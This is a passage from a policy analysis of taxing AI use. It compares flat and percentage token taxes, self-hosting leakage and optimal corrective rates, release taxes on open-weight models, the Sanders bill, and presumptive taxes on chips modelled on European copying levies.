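The table applies this to the 40-cent server, with three provider prices. The first two are averages that OpenRouter reports for the week of November 9, one for customers whose use looks like that of software agents and one for customers whose use looks human. The agent-like customers pay less per token because much of their input is cached, and providers charge far less for cached input. The third price is based on the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Patil's study, with two tokens read for each one written.

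| Provider's price per million tokens | Break-even without a tax | Break-even with a 50-cent tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.12 (agents on OpenRouter) | Never | 65% |
| $0.41 (people on OpenRouter) | 98% | 44% |
| $7.00 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, list price) | 5.7% | 5.3% |

The comparison is rough. The averages cover many models, most of them cheaper to run than Kimi K3, and a server running agents could cache their repeated input and so process more tokens an hour. Both would make self-hosting cheaper than the table shows. Whatever the exact numbers, a flat tax completely changes the calculation for people who buy cheap tokens and hardly changes it for people who buy expensive ones.

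This is a problem for a flat tax because the cheap tokens come largely from open-weight models. Their buyers can avoid the tax by downloading the same weights and getting the same answers from their own servers, while customers of a closed model have to give up that model.

A 10% tax on the price would lower every break-even point by about 9%. The 98% in the table would become 89%, and self-hosting would still never save the average agent customer money. A percentage tax probably drives fewer people to self-host than a flat tax that raises the same revenue.

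Not many companies can keep a server busy enough to benefit from the flat tax. A 40-hour working week is 24% of the hours in a week, so a company whose employees use AI during office hours could never reach 44% utilisation, however many employees it had. It could instead rent machines by the hour and release them at night, though it would pay more per hour. Agents that work overnight would make 44% much easier to reach. At that level, the server processes about 600 million tokens a day. Agent requests on OpenRouter averaged 86,200 tokens in October, so about 7,000 requests a day would be enough to reach it. Agents often make dozens of requests to finish one task, so a software company with a few dozen busy developers could plausibly make that many.

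Smaller customers would mostly keep using hosted AI and pay the tax. The AI Daily Brief objects to a flat token tax partly because large firms could negotiate discounts, reserve capacity or self-host, while the tax would discourage everyone else from experimenting.

Buying older hardware makes little sense with or without the tax. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculated how long a purchase would take to pay for itself at the API prices of the time. A $2,000 graphics card running a small model took three months at most. A $240,000 cluster running Kimi K2 took 69 months compared with using GPT-5, and a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would have cut that to about 65. API prices have since fallen so far that the cluster's monthly output of 507 million tokens would cost only $208 at OpenRouter's average of 41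 cents per million, while the electricity to produce it would cost about $160. Even with the tax, the cluster would now need more than 60 years to pay for itself.

Households differ because many already own a suitable computer and pay only for electricity. The home server with two graphics cards is under heavy load for less than four hours a day, which uses about $11 of electricity a month. If its owner bought the same tokens from a provider, a 50-cent tax would add about $3,400 a month, or $660 if the tax left out cached input. Avoiding either charge would soon cover the price of the cards. But very few households use AI on this scale. A student who uses a million tokens a month would owe 50 cents, which gives them little reason to install a local model.

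### Quality, staff and privacy

A tax of 50 cents per million tokens gives customers who need the best model little reason to switch. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, but the gap is larger in some kinds of work. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, a closed model from Google scored 89% and one of DeepSeek's open-weight models scored 41%. In July, Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30% of the tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times that of other labs. Most of its customers have not switched, although they could already save far more than 50 cents per million tokens by doing so.

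When customers do respond to price, they often choose a cheaper hosted model. Kitson reports that nine out of ten teams that had used Claude Fable 5 on the gateway cut back in August, and that more of them switched to Anthropic's Opus 5, at about half the price, than to any other model. Vercel found that three in four of its larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. Changing models on a gateway takes one line of code, while moving to a private cluster can take months. A percentage tax would fall when a customer chose a cheaper model, but a flat tax would fall only if the new model used fewer tokens. A flat tax therefore gives customers more reason to consider leaving providers altogether.

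Staff costs discourage all but the largest users from self-hosting. Pan and colleagues leave these costs out of their calculation, and the 40-cent estimate for the B300 server also excludes them. If a company had to hire an engineer to look after its server, at a total cost of $200,000 a year, avoiding a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would cover that cost only if the company used 400 billion tokens a year. That is 1.1 billion a day, or about 80% of what the server can process. A company whose existing engineers had time to look after the server would need to use far fewer tokens. In Mozilla's survey, developers who had given up on open models were more likely than those still using them to complain of operational problems, but no more likely to complain of cost.

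Some hospitals and banks self-host for privacy, because they cannot or will not send their data to a provider. They would do so at any likely tax rate. They therefore add to the use outside the tax now, but a tax would not bring many more of them. Privacy can also discourage self-hosting, because organizations that keep their data in the building are responsible for protecting it. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models.

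### Switching to foreign providers

Customers can also avoid a national tax by buying from a provider abroad. According to The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman, the critic of Cuban's plan, argues that a tax on American providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign ones, because American companies would send more of their requests overseas. Palmer Luckey made a similar prediction about foreign models.

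Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that American businesses were already turning to Chinese open-weight models in August. The four labs behind Vercel's open-weight figure are all Chinese. Their customers have shown they will buy from a foreign seller to save money, and they don't need their own hardware to do it.

The strength of the objection depends on who owes the tax. If only American providers owe it, Friedman is right, and the effect could be large and quick. But a government can tax sales according to where the customer is. European countries already do this with VAT on digital services, and foreign companies that sell to European consumers have to register and pay. Unlike self-hosting, buying from a foreign provider produces a token count and a bill, so the information needed for the tax exists. Enforcing payment is hard when the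 provider has no American office or assets. An American gateway could collect the tax from customers who buy through it, but customers can also go directly to the provider.

Luckey's point about foreign models is weaker, because an American company that hosts a Chinese model would owe the same tax as OpenAI. If all sellers paid a flat tax, Chinese models would become less attractive relative to American ones. Vaughan-Nichols estimates from Vercel's data that closed-weight tokens cost about 7.8 times as much as open-weight ones. If the prices were 78 cents and 10 cents, a 50-cent tax on both would raise them to $1.28 and 60 cents, and the closed model would cost only about twice as much as the open one.

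### Leakage and the best tax rate

Leakage is the share of a fall in taxed use that reappears as untaxed use. If a tax reduces the use of AI providers by 100 million tokens, and the same customers then process 30 million more tokens on their own machines, leakage is 0.3. The customers have given up the other 70 million tokens of use.

Leakage matters most for a corrective tax. If such a tax covered all AI use, the best rate would equal the harm per token. When self-hosting escapes, the best rate on provider use is

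> t = e_T − λe_U

where t is the tax per million tokens, e_T is the harm from a million taxed tokens, e_U is the harm from a million untaxed ones, and λ is leakage.

To see why, imagine raising the tax slightly, just enough to deter a million taxed tokens. Outsiders gain e_T because that harm no longer happens. The users lose something too. The tokens they give up were worth just enough to them to cover the provider's price plus the tax, and since the price only covers the cost of producing the tokens, society loses a net benefit of t. Meanwhile, some of the use moves to private machines and does harm of λe_U there. The self-hosters themselves gain almost nothing from the move, because those who switch in response to a tiny rise were nearly indifferent beforehand. Putting these together:

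> net gain per million taxed tokens deterred = e_T − t − λe_U

As long as this is positive, raising the tax does more good than harm. It is zero at the best rate, and setting it to zero gives the formula.

Suppose that provider use does 20 cents of harm per million tokens and self-hosted use does 50 cents, perhaps because no provider is watching for abuse. Without leakage, the best tax is 20 cents per million tokens. With leakage of 0.3, every million tokens of provider use that the tax deters leads to 15 cents of harm from self-hosted use, so the best tax is only 5 cents. At 0.4 it is zero. Above that, the formula gives a negative tax, so the government should subsidise AI providers to draw people away from self-hosting. At 0.6, the best subsidy is 10 cents.

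The result depends heavily on how the two harms compare. If both were 20 cents, leakage of 0.3 would lower the best tax only to 14 cents, and it would stay above zero as long as leakage was below 1.

The approach comes from the economist Peter Diamond's 1973 paper *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*. Diamond asked how to set a single tax on a product when some buyers do more harm than others and the government can't tell them apart. The best rate is an average of the harms, with each buyer weighted by how much the tax changes their consumption. With leakage, self-hosters get a negative weight because a tax on providers increases self-hosting.

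The same formula can cover untaxed foreign providers by subtracting a separate term for them. If a fifth of the use that taxed providers lose moves to private machines, where it does 50 cents of harm, and another three tenths moves to foreign providers, where it does 20 cents, the best tax is 20 − 10 − 6 = 4 cents.

The formula does not include the current share of self-hosting. If half of all AI use were self-hosted for privacy and none of the other half would move, leakage would be zero and the best tax on providers would be the full 20 cents. The existing self-hosted use would still do unpriced harm, but lowering the tax on everyone else would not reduce it. Even a perfect count of today's self-hosted tokens would not be enough to set the rate, because a government would need to know how that count changes when provider prices rise.

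The simple version rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful for AI. It assumes that providers charge no more than their costs. If they charge more, customers already use less than they would at cost, and the best tax is lower by the amount of the markup. It also assumes that the revenue has no special value, but a government that could use the money to cut a more damaging tax would want a higher rate. Finally, it treats tokens as interchangeable, although a small local model may need more of them than a large hosted one to do the same job.

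Leakage would also probably vary with the tax rate. A 5-cent tax would lower the 98% break-even point in the table only to 87%, which few companies can reach, while a 50-cent tax would lower it to 44%. Leakage would probably be small at first and rise steeply once the tax made self-hosting cheaper for many companies. The leakage figure in the formula should be the one at the tax rate the formula recommends. For example, if leakage is 0.1 when the tax is 15 cents, 15 cents satisfies the formula with the harms above, even if a 50-cent tax would cause far more leakage.

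In the first months of a tax, little use would move to self-hosting, because companies have contracts with providers and no servers of their own. After a few years, they could have bought hardware and trained staff, and they would have reason to keep using that hardware even if the government repealed the tax.

Leakage can even exceed 1 among companies that switch. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for businesses adopting AI, sets the price of a token at zero for self-hosters, because they pay only for GPU time. Extra tokens cost them almost nothing until the server is full. A company that kept its use of a provider to a billion tokens a month to limit its bill might run two billion on its own server. The tax would then have added two billion untaxed tokens a month while removing only one billion taxed ones.

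## Taxing the release of open-weight models

Anyone who self-hosts a model depends on someone having published its weights. Few organisations can afford to train a large model, so a government could tax publication and collect from a small number of publishers instead of millions of users. Each publisher would pay when it released a model, for later use on machines it cannot monitor.

Publication is also the last moment when anyone controls the model, because developers lose that control once the weights are public, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A publisher that had to pay for the expected harm of a release would have a reason to test the model more thoroughly, publish a weaker version or keep the weights private. Publication is therefore a good time to charge a corrective tax, but deciding what to charge for is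 much harder than deciding when to charge.

### What the charge could depend on

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest tax base to write into law. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the operations each company uses as one possible base for a corrective tax, and Zvi Mowshowitz preferred a tax on large training runs to one on API calls. A developer would owe either tax even if it never published the model. Either could be narrowed to charge only developers that publish their models.

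Training compute is a poor indicator of how much a model will be self-hosted, because the fewest people can run the models that take the most compute to train. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A dense model the size of Muse Glimmer, which runs on a gaming graphics card, would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, a common legal threshold for a large model. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls size thresholds "brittle" because developers can restructure to avoid the cutoff.

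Tested capability is closer to what a risk tax is meant to price. The nearest proposal, in the same paper, is to use benchmarks to decide exemptions, so that a tax falls more heavily on systems that fail a public standard. It would adjust a tax on AI companies and isn't specific to publishing weights. Governments can already do some of the testing. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says the US standards agency NIST identified a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. But a ranking doesn't translate into a dollar amount. Testers would also have to remove the model's safeguards before measuring its capability, because the committee says anyone can do so with a few thousand dollars of computing.

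A government could charge for each download, though no one seems to advocate this. Hugging Face and LM Studio list about 770,000 downloads of Muse Glimmer between them, so a $32 charge would have raised about $25 million. The download site could collect it from the user, who would at least see a price. But downloads don't measure use, so someone who tried the model once could pay as much as a company that ran it day and night.

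Licence income is easier to tax because the money already changes hands. Moonshot AI lets anyone download and modify Kimi K3, but companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement if they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares these terms with those of other developers. Alibaba has added a revenue threshold to its largest Qwen model but not to a smaller one. Moonshot has asked large cloud companies for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Lü's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service began offering the model under a revenue-sharing deal in September.

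A tax on this income would mostly fall on hosted use, which an ordinary token tax already covers because Amazon and the other hosts are AI providers. The K3 licence exempts companies that run the model internally, so if a bank processed a trillion tokens with K3 on its own servers, neither Moonshot nor the government would receive anything. The sums are also small so far. Huxiu puts the 2025 revenue of SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of tokens, at about $7.7 million, far below the threshold. Even hosted use was hard to count. When the talks became public in August, Moonshot and the American cloud companies had not agreed how to audit the tokens sold, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*.

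The last option is a refundable bond, which the publisher would deposit at release and get back after, say, five years if the model had caused no serious harm. American coal companies post bonds to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, but a bond for model weights is so far only a theoretical option. At an interest rate of 8%, a $25 million deposit would cost the publisher $2 million a year, which is much easier to bear than a $25 million tax. Deciding when to return the deposit would be harder than it is for a mine, where an inspector can look at the restored land. An investigator would have to trace an attack to one model that the attacker may have altered or combined with others. The weights would also remain in circulation after the bond had expired.

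### A $25 million bill for a free product

Suppose a government wants a release tax to stand in for a token tax of 50 cents per million tokens. It expects people to process 50 trillion tokens with a new model on their own machines, so the publisher owes

> 50 million million tokens × $0.50 per million = $25 million

This is not an especially large amount of use. The hosting company Fireworks processes most of it in a day, and about 600 home servers like the two-card machine described earlier would process it all in a year.

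An AI provider that sold 50 trillion tokens would owe the same $25 million, but it could add the tax to its customers' bills. The publisher of a free model has no such bills and may earn nothing from this use. The 50 trillion figure is also a guess, and nobody could correct it later without token counts from self-hosted machines.

The charge acts as a ban whenever it exceeds what the publisher gains from the release. The publisher can gain even when the download is free. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own machines. A chip company can gain by selling hardware to the people who run its free models, and a university lab gains a reputation.

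Suppose releasing a model is worth $5 million to its publisher and $200 million to its users, and its use does $25 million of harm to outsiders. The release leaves society $180 million better off. But with a $25 million release tax, the publisher would lose $20 million by releasing the model, so it would keep the weights private. Any release tax above $5 million would have the same effect. If users instead paid a tax on the tokens they generate, it would raise the same $25 million out of their $200 million gain, and they would keep using the model for anything worth more to them than the tax.

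The publisher could try to recover the tax by charging for downloads. Buyers would then share copies unless the licence forbade it, and a model with such a licence would no longer be open in the usual sense. Companies that sell chips or cloud services could most easily absorb the tax as a marketing cost. Universities and non-profit labs would probably be the first to stop publishing.

A release tax also gives individual users no reason to use less. Once the weights are on a laptop, another million tokens cost only the electricity, whether the publisher paid $25 million in tax or nothing. A student who leaves an agent running all night on a pointless task has no more reason to stop it than without the tax. A token tax discourages the least valuable requests first, but a release tax that the publisher pays doesn't discourage any of them. If the tax stops the release, users lose the useful requests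 along with the pointless ones, or take both to another model.

Irwin and colleagues would tax AI services at the point of sale, partly to avoid distorting AI development. A release tax falls only on developers who release their models' weights.

### Why the same idea works for carbon

The carbon tax is the most obvious model for collecting a tax at the source. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, calculated that the United States could cover 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting at fewer than 3,000 points, and close to 90% at a modest extra cost. For oil, the government would collect from 146 refineries rather than from the owners of 247 million registered vehicles. Judged only by the number of collection points, open-weight models look even better suited to this approach, since far fewer than 3,000 publishers release large models.

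A carbon tax relies on the fact that a unit of fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever and whenever somebody burns it. Crude oil produces about 74 kg of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units of energy, whether it powers a truck or a furnace, so a tax on the fuel is effectively a tax on the emissions. The tax also relies on having the same economic effects no matter who pays it. When the refinery pays, the price of petrol goes up, and drivers cut back as if they had paid the tax themselves.

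Neither fact is true of free weights. A tonne of fuel can be burned only once, so its emissions are fixed when it leaves the refinery, but a copy of weights never wears out, and nothing a tax office could measure at release determines how much it will be used. One copy may sit unused on a hard drive while an identical one processes hundreds of millions of tokens a day, and the owner of either can make more copies for almost nothing. Because the model is free, its publisher also can't pass the tax on to users through the price.

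Metcalf and Weisbach's solutions to the harder cases don't help much either. They would give a credit for fuel that nobody burns, such as oil that ends up in asphalt. The equivalent here would be a refund for weights that people download and never run, but no official could check the claim. For goods from countries without a carbon tax, they propose a border tax based on average emissions, which a company could reduce by proving that its own emissions were lower. The border tax works because shipments have to pass through customs, which a download from a Chinese server doesn't do.

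Foreign supply also limits the effectiveness of fuel taxes, but less severely. Weisbach and Kortum (2023) explain that a tax on domestic extraction raises the global price of energy. The higher price gives foreign producers a reason to extract more, but they have to drill new wells to do it. A foreign publisher, by contrast, could replace every American model with weights it has already posted, at no extra cost.

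### Old weights, foreign weights and copies

No tax can recall weights that are already public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is free to download from anywhere in the world, and so is Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every developer stopped publishing tomorrow, self-hosters could keep using both indefinitely. The gap would shrink as old models fall further behind the ones that AI providers sell, but it would not close, because a model that reads invoices well enough today will still be able to do so in 2030.

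Foreign publishers are a bigger problem for an American tax, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on a common scale. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. A tax that stopped American releases but missed Chinese ones would remove the weaker of these two models and leave the stronger one untaxed.

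The government has some leverage over foreign publishers that earn money in America. For example, it could order Amazon to withhold the tax from Moonshot's share of the revenue. That works only as long as Moonshot's American income is worth more to it than the tax costs, and it doesn't work for a publisher that charges hosts nothing, as DeepSeek does with its V4-Pro model.

American officials have been cautious even about measures simpler than a tax. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developers over claims that they had copied American models. A month later, according to *Trump administration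 weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Since the government is hesitant to require even disclosure, it is unlikely to start by taxing Moonshot.

Modified copies need their own rule. Anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and the House Homeland Security Committee says that tracing the results is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. Taxing every altered copy as a new release would mean that a hobbyist who posted a compressed version of Muse Glimmer owed tax, while exempting all altered copies would let a company improve a free Chinese model and publish it untaxed. One compromise is to tax only the added training, but this would barely tax the removal of safeguards, which takes very little training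 and may add more risk than months of ordinary improvements.

Publishers can also release models without using the large hosting sites. In 2023, the French developer Mistral released its first model through BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to each other. Earlier that year, somebody leaked the first Llama model, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, and it spread the same way. A release tax would have to specify whether a company owes anything when somebody else publishes its weights without permission.

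Some writers think that objections of this sort would count against almost any law. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, and compares his argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Legitimate companies probably do much of the self-hosting, and most of them would obey a law restricting which models they could use, so a release rule could affect a lot of ordinary use. It would do much less about deliberate misuse, and that limitation matters most if the tax is meant to price risk.

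### What the public gains from free weights

Supporters of open release usually argue that it benefits many people besides the publisher. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that it increases competition, lowers prices, helps researchers reproduce each other's work and lets outsiders look for flaws. They cite an estimate that switching from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. They were writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The $25 billion is what consumers would have saved by switching, not what open models have actually saved them. Part of it would also come from hosted open-weight models, which a government can tax without taxing their release.

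Even a much smaller benefit would matter for the tax, because a corrective tax should count both the harms the publisher doesn't pay for and the gains it can't charge for. The result could be a subsidy for a model that does little harm and helps thousands of researchers.

A 2024 review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence of extra danger to justify restrictions on open-weight models, according to Ramaswamy and Perault. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* also reports that supporters of restrictions argued that withholding models trained on biological data could make biological weapons harder to develop.

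The evidence of danger has grown since then. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had considered it too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

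These events strengthen the case for charging somebody, but the charge should reflect the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do. NTIA's review compared open-weight models with closed ones in this way, and the same reasoning applies to comparisons among open-weight models. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, anyone could already download the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Ergo's users would otherwise have run Kimi, its release adds little harm, even if it processes trillions of self-hosted tokens. A well-designed release tax would fall mostly on models more capable than any already available to download. Those models currently come from China, where an American tax is hardest to collect.

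A tax is also poorly suited to a model that is plainly too dangerous to publish, because a rich company could pay $25 million and publish it anyway. The same charge would stop a university from releasing a harmless model. For publishers that cannot afford it, a uniform release tax would work much like a blanket ban. Anthropic and NVIDIA both opposed blanket bans on open-weight models in July and asked regulators to concentrate on specific risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), though NVIDIA has a commercial interest because self-hosters buy its chips.

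*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argues for regulating deployment, including a company's internal use, but not release. Large technology companies can make money from a model without releasing it, so rules on release barely affect them. A release tax would favor them in the same way, because a company that keeps its weights private and sells access to the model would owe nothing.

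### How the Sanders bill treats free models

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), S. 4825, on June 18. The bill explicitly covers the distribution of models, though it is not a release tax. It would make large AI companies give newly issued shares to a public fund until the government owned half of each company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

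Under the bill, a company owes the tax if it takes in more than $200 million in a year from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The definition doesn't require payment, so publishing the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would count even though the download is free.

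A free download wouldn't create a tax debt just by counting as an AI service, because it adds no receipts toward the $200 million. A lab that gave away every model and had no other AI income would owe nothing, however many tokens people processed with its weights. Fees from hosting companies would count as receipts. The AI receipts of other companies under the same ownership would also count, so a developer couldn't avoid the tax by moving its paid services into a sister company.

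A company already above the threshold owes half its shares whether or not it publishes models. Amazon, which rents out AI data centers on a huge scale, would owe the tax with or without Ergo. For a company just under the threshold, the bill slightly favours giving models away. A developer with $190 million in AI receipts could sell access to its next model and risk losing half the company, or publish the weights for free and stay below the threshold.

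Another part of the bill could discourage free release much more than the tax does. A company that meets the definition would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses, and no company with other lines of business could own the AI business. Meta publishes free models and makes most of its money from advertising. If its AI receipts exceeded $200 million, it would have to part with its AI business, which would then need its own reasons and funding to give models away.

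Chinese publishers would be largely out of reach. The bill applies to "any corporation or partnership", with no explicit exemption for foreign ones, but the United States has no practical way to make a company in Beijing issue half its shares to the Treasury. Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes the targets as the largest AI companies in America. To prevent companies from moving abroad to escape the tax, the bill treats some foreign companies as American if they acquire an American AI company and the old shareholders keep more than half the stock, or if the managers mostly stay in the United States. This rule would not apply to Moonshot, because it was never American.

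## Taxing chips, devices and electricity

A self-hoster can get model weights from a Chinese server or a memory stick, but the hardware to run them has to come from a factory. A few companies design most AI chips, and imported chips pass through customs. A government could therefore tax AI use when somebody buys the hardware, based on how much the buyer will probably use it. This is a presumptive tax, which falls on something easy to observe (a chip) instead of something hard to observe (the tokens it processes). Albrecht calls it a tax on the stock of computing rather than the flow of tokens, and objects mainly that it taxes productive capital.

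### Four years of tokens in one payment

The calculation multiplies the chip's expected lifetime output by the rate:

> tax at sale = tokens per second × utilisation × seconds of use expected × tax per token

A server chip that runs Kimi K3 at 2,000 tokens a second, at 50% utilisation, processes about 126 billion tokens in four years (about 126 million seconds). At a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, the buyer would owe $63,000. At 10% utilisation, the buyer would owe $12,600.

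The speed is even harder to estimate than the utilisation, because it depends on which model the buyer runs. Wccftech lists results from MLPerf, the industry benchmark, for NVIDIA's GB300 system, which uses the same generation of chip as the B300 servers described earlier. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, published a result for a smaller model on four of the same chips. The table shows the tax per chip at these speeds.

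| Model | Tokens per second per chip | Tax at 50% utilisation | Tax at 10% utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13,400 | $420,000 | $84,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,064 | $254,000 | $51,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000 | $63,000 | $12,600 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 259 | $8,200 | $1,600 |

The largest figure is more than 250 times the smallest, for the same generation of chip. A customs officer can't know which row applies, and the buyer may not know either, since most of the models the chip will run over four years don't exist yet. A B300 and its electricity cost about $127,000 over five years, and a tax based on DeepSeek-R1 would be twice that.

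Software improvements quickly make the estimate outdated. In September 2025, NVIDIA reported 2,907 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300 system. In the next edition of the benchmark, the figure was 8,064. A tax based on the older result would have been $92,000 per chip at 50% utilisation, but a buyer who later updated the software would have paid only 18 cents per million tokens.

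The tax also has to distinguish between chips. In the same September results, an older H200 produced 556 tokens a second. If every chip were taxed $92,000, an H200 owner would pay about $2.61 per million tokens, compared with 50 cents for a GB300 owner. A schedule based on tested speed would be fairer, but someone would have to keep it up to date. Exempting slower hardware could let buyers avoid the tax by combining exempt cards. In Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*, four of Intel's Arc Pro B60 workstation cards produced 3,009 tokens a second with an older 70-billion-parameter model, while eight B200s produced 65,770. At those speeds, eleven exempt cards would roughly replace one taxed B200, at least for models that fit on them.

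### Who overpays and who underpays

A levy on personal devices relies on even rougher averages. Muse Glimmer writes 26.6 tokens a second on an M5 Max laptop. Running it for an hour a day for four years would produce 140 million tokens and a tax of $70, or $132 with Meta's drafter. Counting the tokens it reads as well would raise the figure. But most people who buy such a laptop probably won't use it this way. If one buyer in ten runs the model for an hour a day and the rest never do, the expected tax per laptop is $7. Charging every buyer $7 would raise the right total, but nine in ten would pay for something they don't do, and the other would pay only a tenth of what they owe.

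The spread is much wider for graphics cards. The tax on an RTX 5090 running Muse Glimmer for an hour a day would be $197, so the owner of the home server with two such cards would pay $394 when buying them, as would someone who bought two to play games. Over four years, a token tax on all of that server's input and output would come to about $165,000, or $32,000 if it excluded cached input.

A tax on business hardware would also reach other uses, because the chips that run language models also train them, forecast weather and simulate molecules. Albrecht asks whether a law would cover a GPU that renders a game or a phone that corrects spelling. He expects any definition to be either so narrow that companies relabel their computing to escape it or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. He also expects lobbying for exemptions, with medical AI and climate modelling as early candidates.

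For a corrective tax, the timing of the payment matters more than these errors. A chip tax is paid at purchase, so, like a release tax, it adds nothing to the cost of the next million tokens. If anything, it gives the owner a reason to spread the cost over more work. The tax can still reduce AI use by discouraging people from buying chips. An AI provider whose servers are full has to buy another chip to sell more tokens, so over a few years a chip tax would raise its prices much as a token tax would. But a company with a half-empty private cluster, or a student with a laptop, can generate more tokens without buying another chip and paying the tax again.

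AI providers would also pay twice if a government charged both taxes. The obvious remedy is to let them subtract the chip tax from the token tax they owe, so that the chip tax falls only on use that the token tax misses. Self-hosters could similarly get a refund if they proved that they used their chips less than the government presumed. But if the presumption were 50% utilisation, companies at 10% would claim back $50,000 and companies at 90% wouldn't report their extra use, so the government would lose money on both. It could avoid this by presuming full use, which would mean a tax of $126,000 on the Kimi K3 chip, and refunding anyone whose records showed less. Companies with lightly used clusters would then have a strong reason to keep good records. This wouldn't work for laptops, because few people would log their use for four years to recover $60.

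### What European copying levies show

European countries have charged presumptive levies on devices for decades, for a similar reason. Many let people copy music and films for private use, and EU law requires those countries to compensate the copyright holders. Nobody can count the copies people make at home, so these countries typically charge the companies that make, import or sell blank discs, music players and other equipment.

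The leading case on how far such a levy can go is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010). SGAE, a collecting society, had demanded that Padawan, a Spanish company, pay the levy on the blank discs and MP3 players it sold. The court accepted that a country may charge suppliers who can pass the cost on, because private copiers are hard to identify and the harm from each copy may be tiny. The country doesn't have to show that a particular buyer copied anything. If a private person buys a device, the law may presume that they use all its functions.

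The court did not extend this presumption to everyone. It ruled that a country cannot apply the levy indiscriminately to equipment that never reaches private users and is clearly meant for uses other than private copying. Letai (2010), in *Private Copying Levy in the Eye of the Storm*, interprets the ruling to mean that companies and public authorities should be exempt.

The same split would suit the household consumption tax that Korinek and Lockwood want, since the levy would apply to laptops sold to private individuals but not to a bank's servers. It would suit a tax on risk badly because it would leave out private clusters. To tax risk, a government would have to presume that businesses use their chips for AI, and a company that bought chips for weather forecasting would have the same complaint as Padawan's business customers.

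In a second case, Austro-Mechana, an Austrian collecting society, sought payment from Strato, a cloud storage company, for copies that users stored on its servers. Strato argued that its Austrian users had already paid a levy in the price of the phones and computers from which they uploaded their files, according to Morrison Foerster's *Are Cloud Service Providers Subject to Copyright Levies?* Copies in the cloud count as private copies, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the judgment, *The 'private copying' exception under the Copyright Directive applies to the storage* (2022), and a country may charge whoever makes or imports the servers. But it doesn't have to charge cloud companies if it compensates copyright holders in some other way. Where one act of copying involves several devices, the levies together must not exceed the possible harm to copyright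 holders.

AI use also often involves several devices. Someone who uses a phone to send questions to a model on a Mac at home would have paid a levy on both, though only the Mac runs the model. A company that rents a server might pay the levy on its chip through the rent, and the levy on employees' laptops when it buys them. Limiting the total levy to the harm is a sensible rule for a corrective tax too, but applying it would require knowing which devices people use together.

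The levies also have a simpler aim than a corrective tax. They exist to compensate copyright holders and don't need to reduce copying, so a rough average can work as long as the total is about right.

### Germany's move from televisions to households

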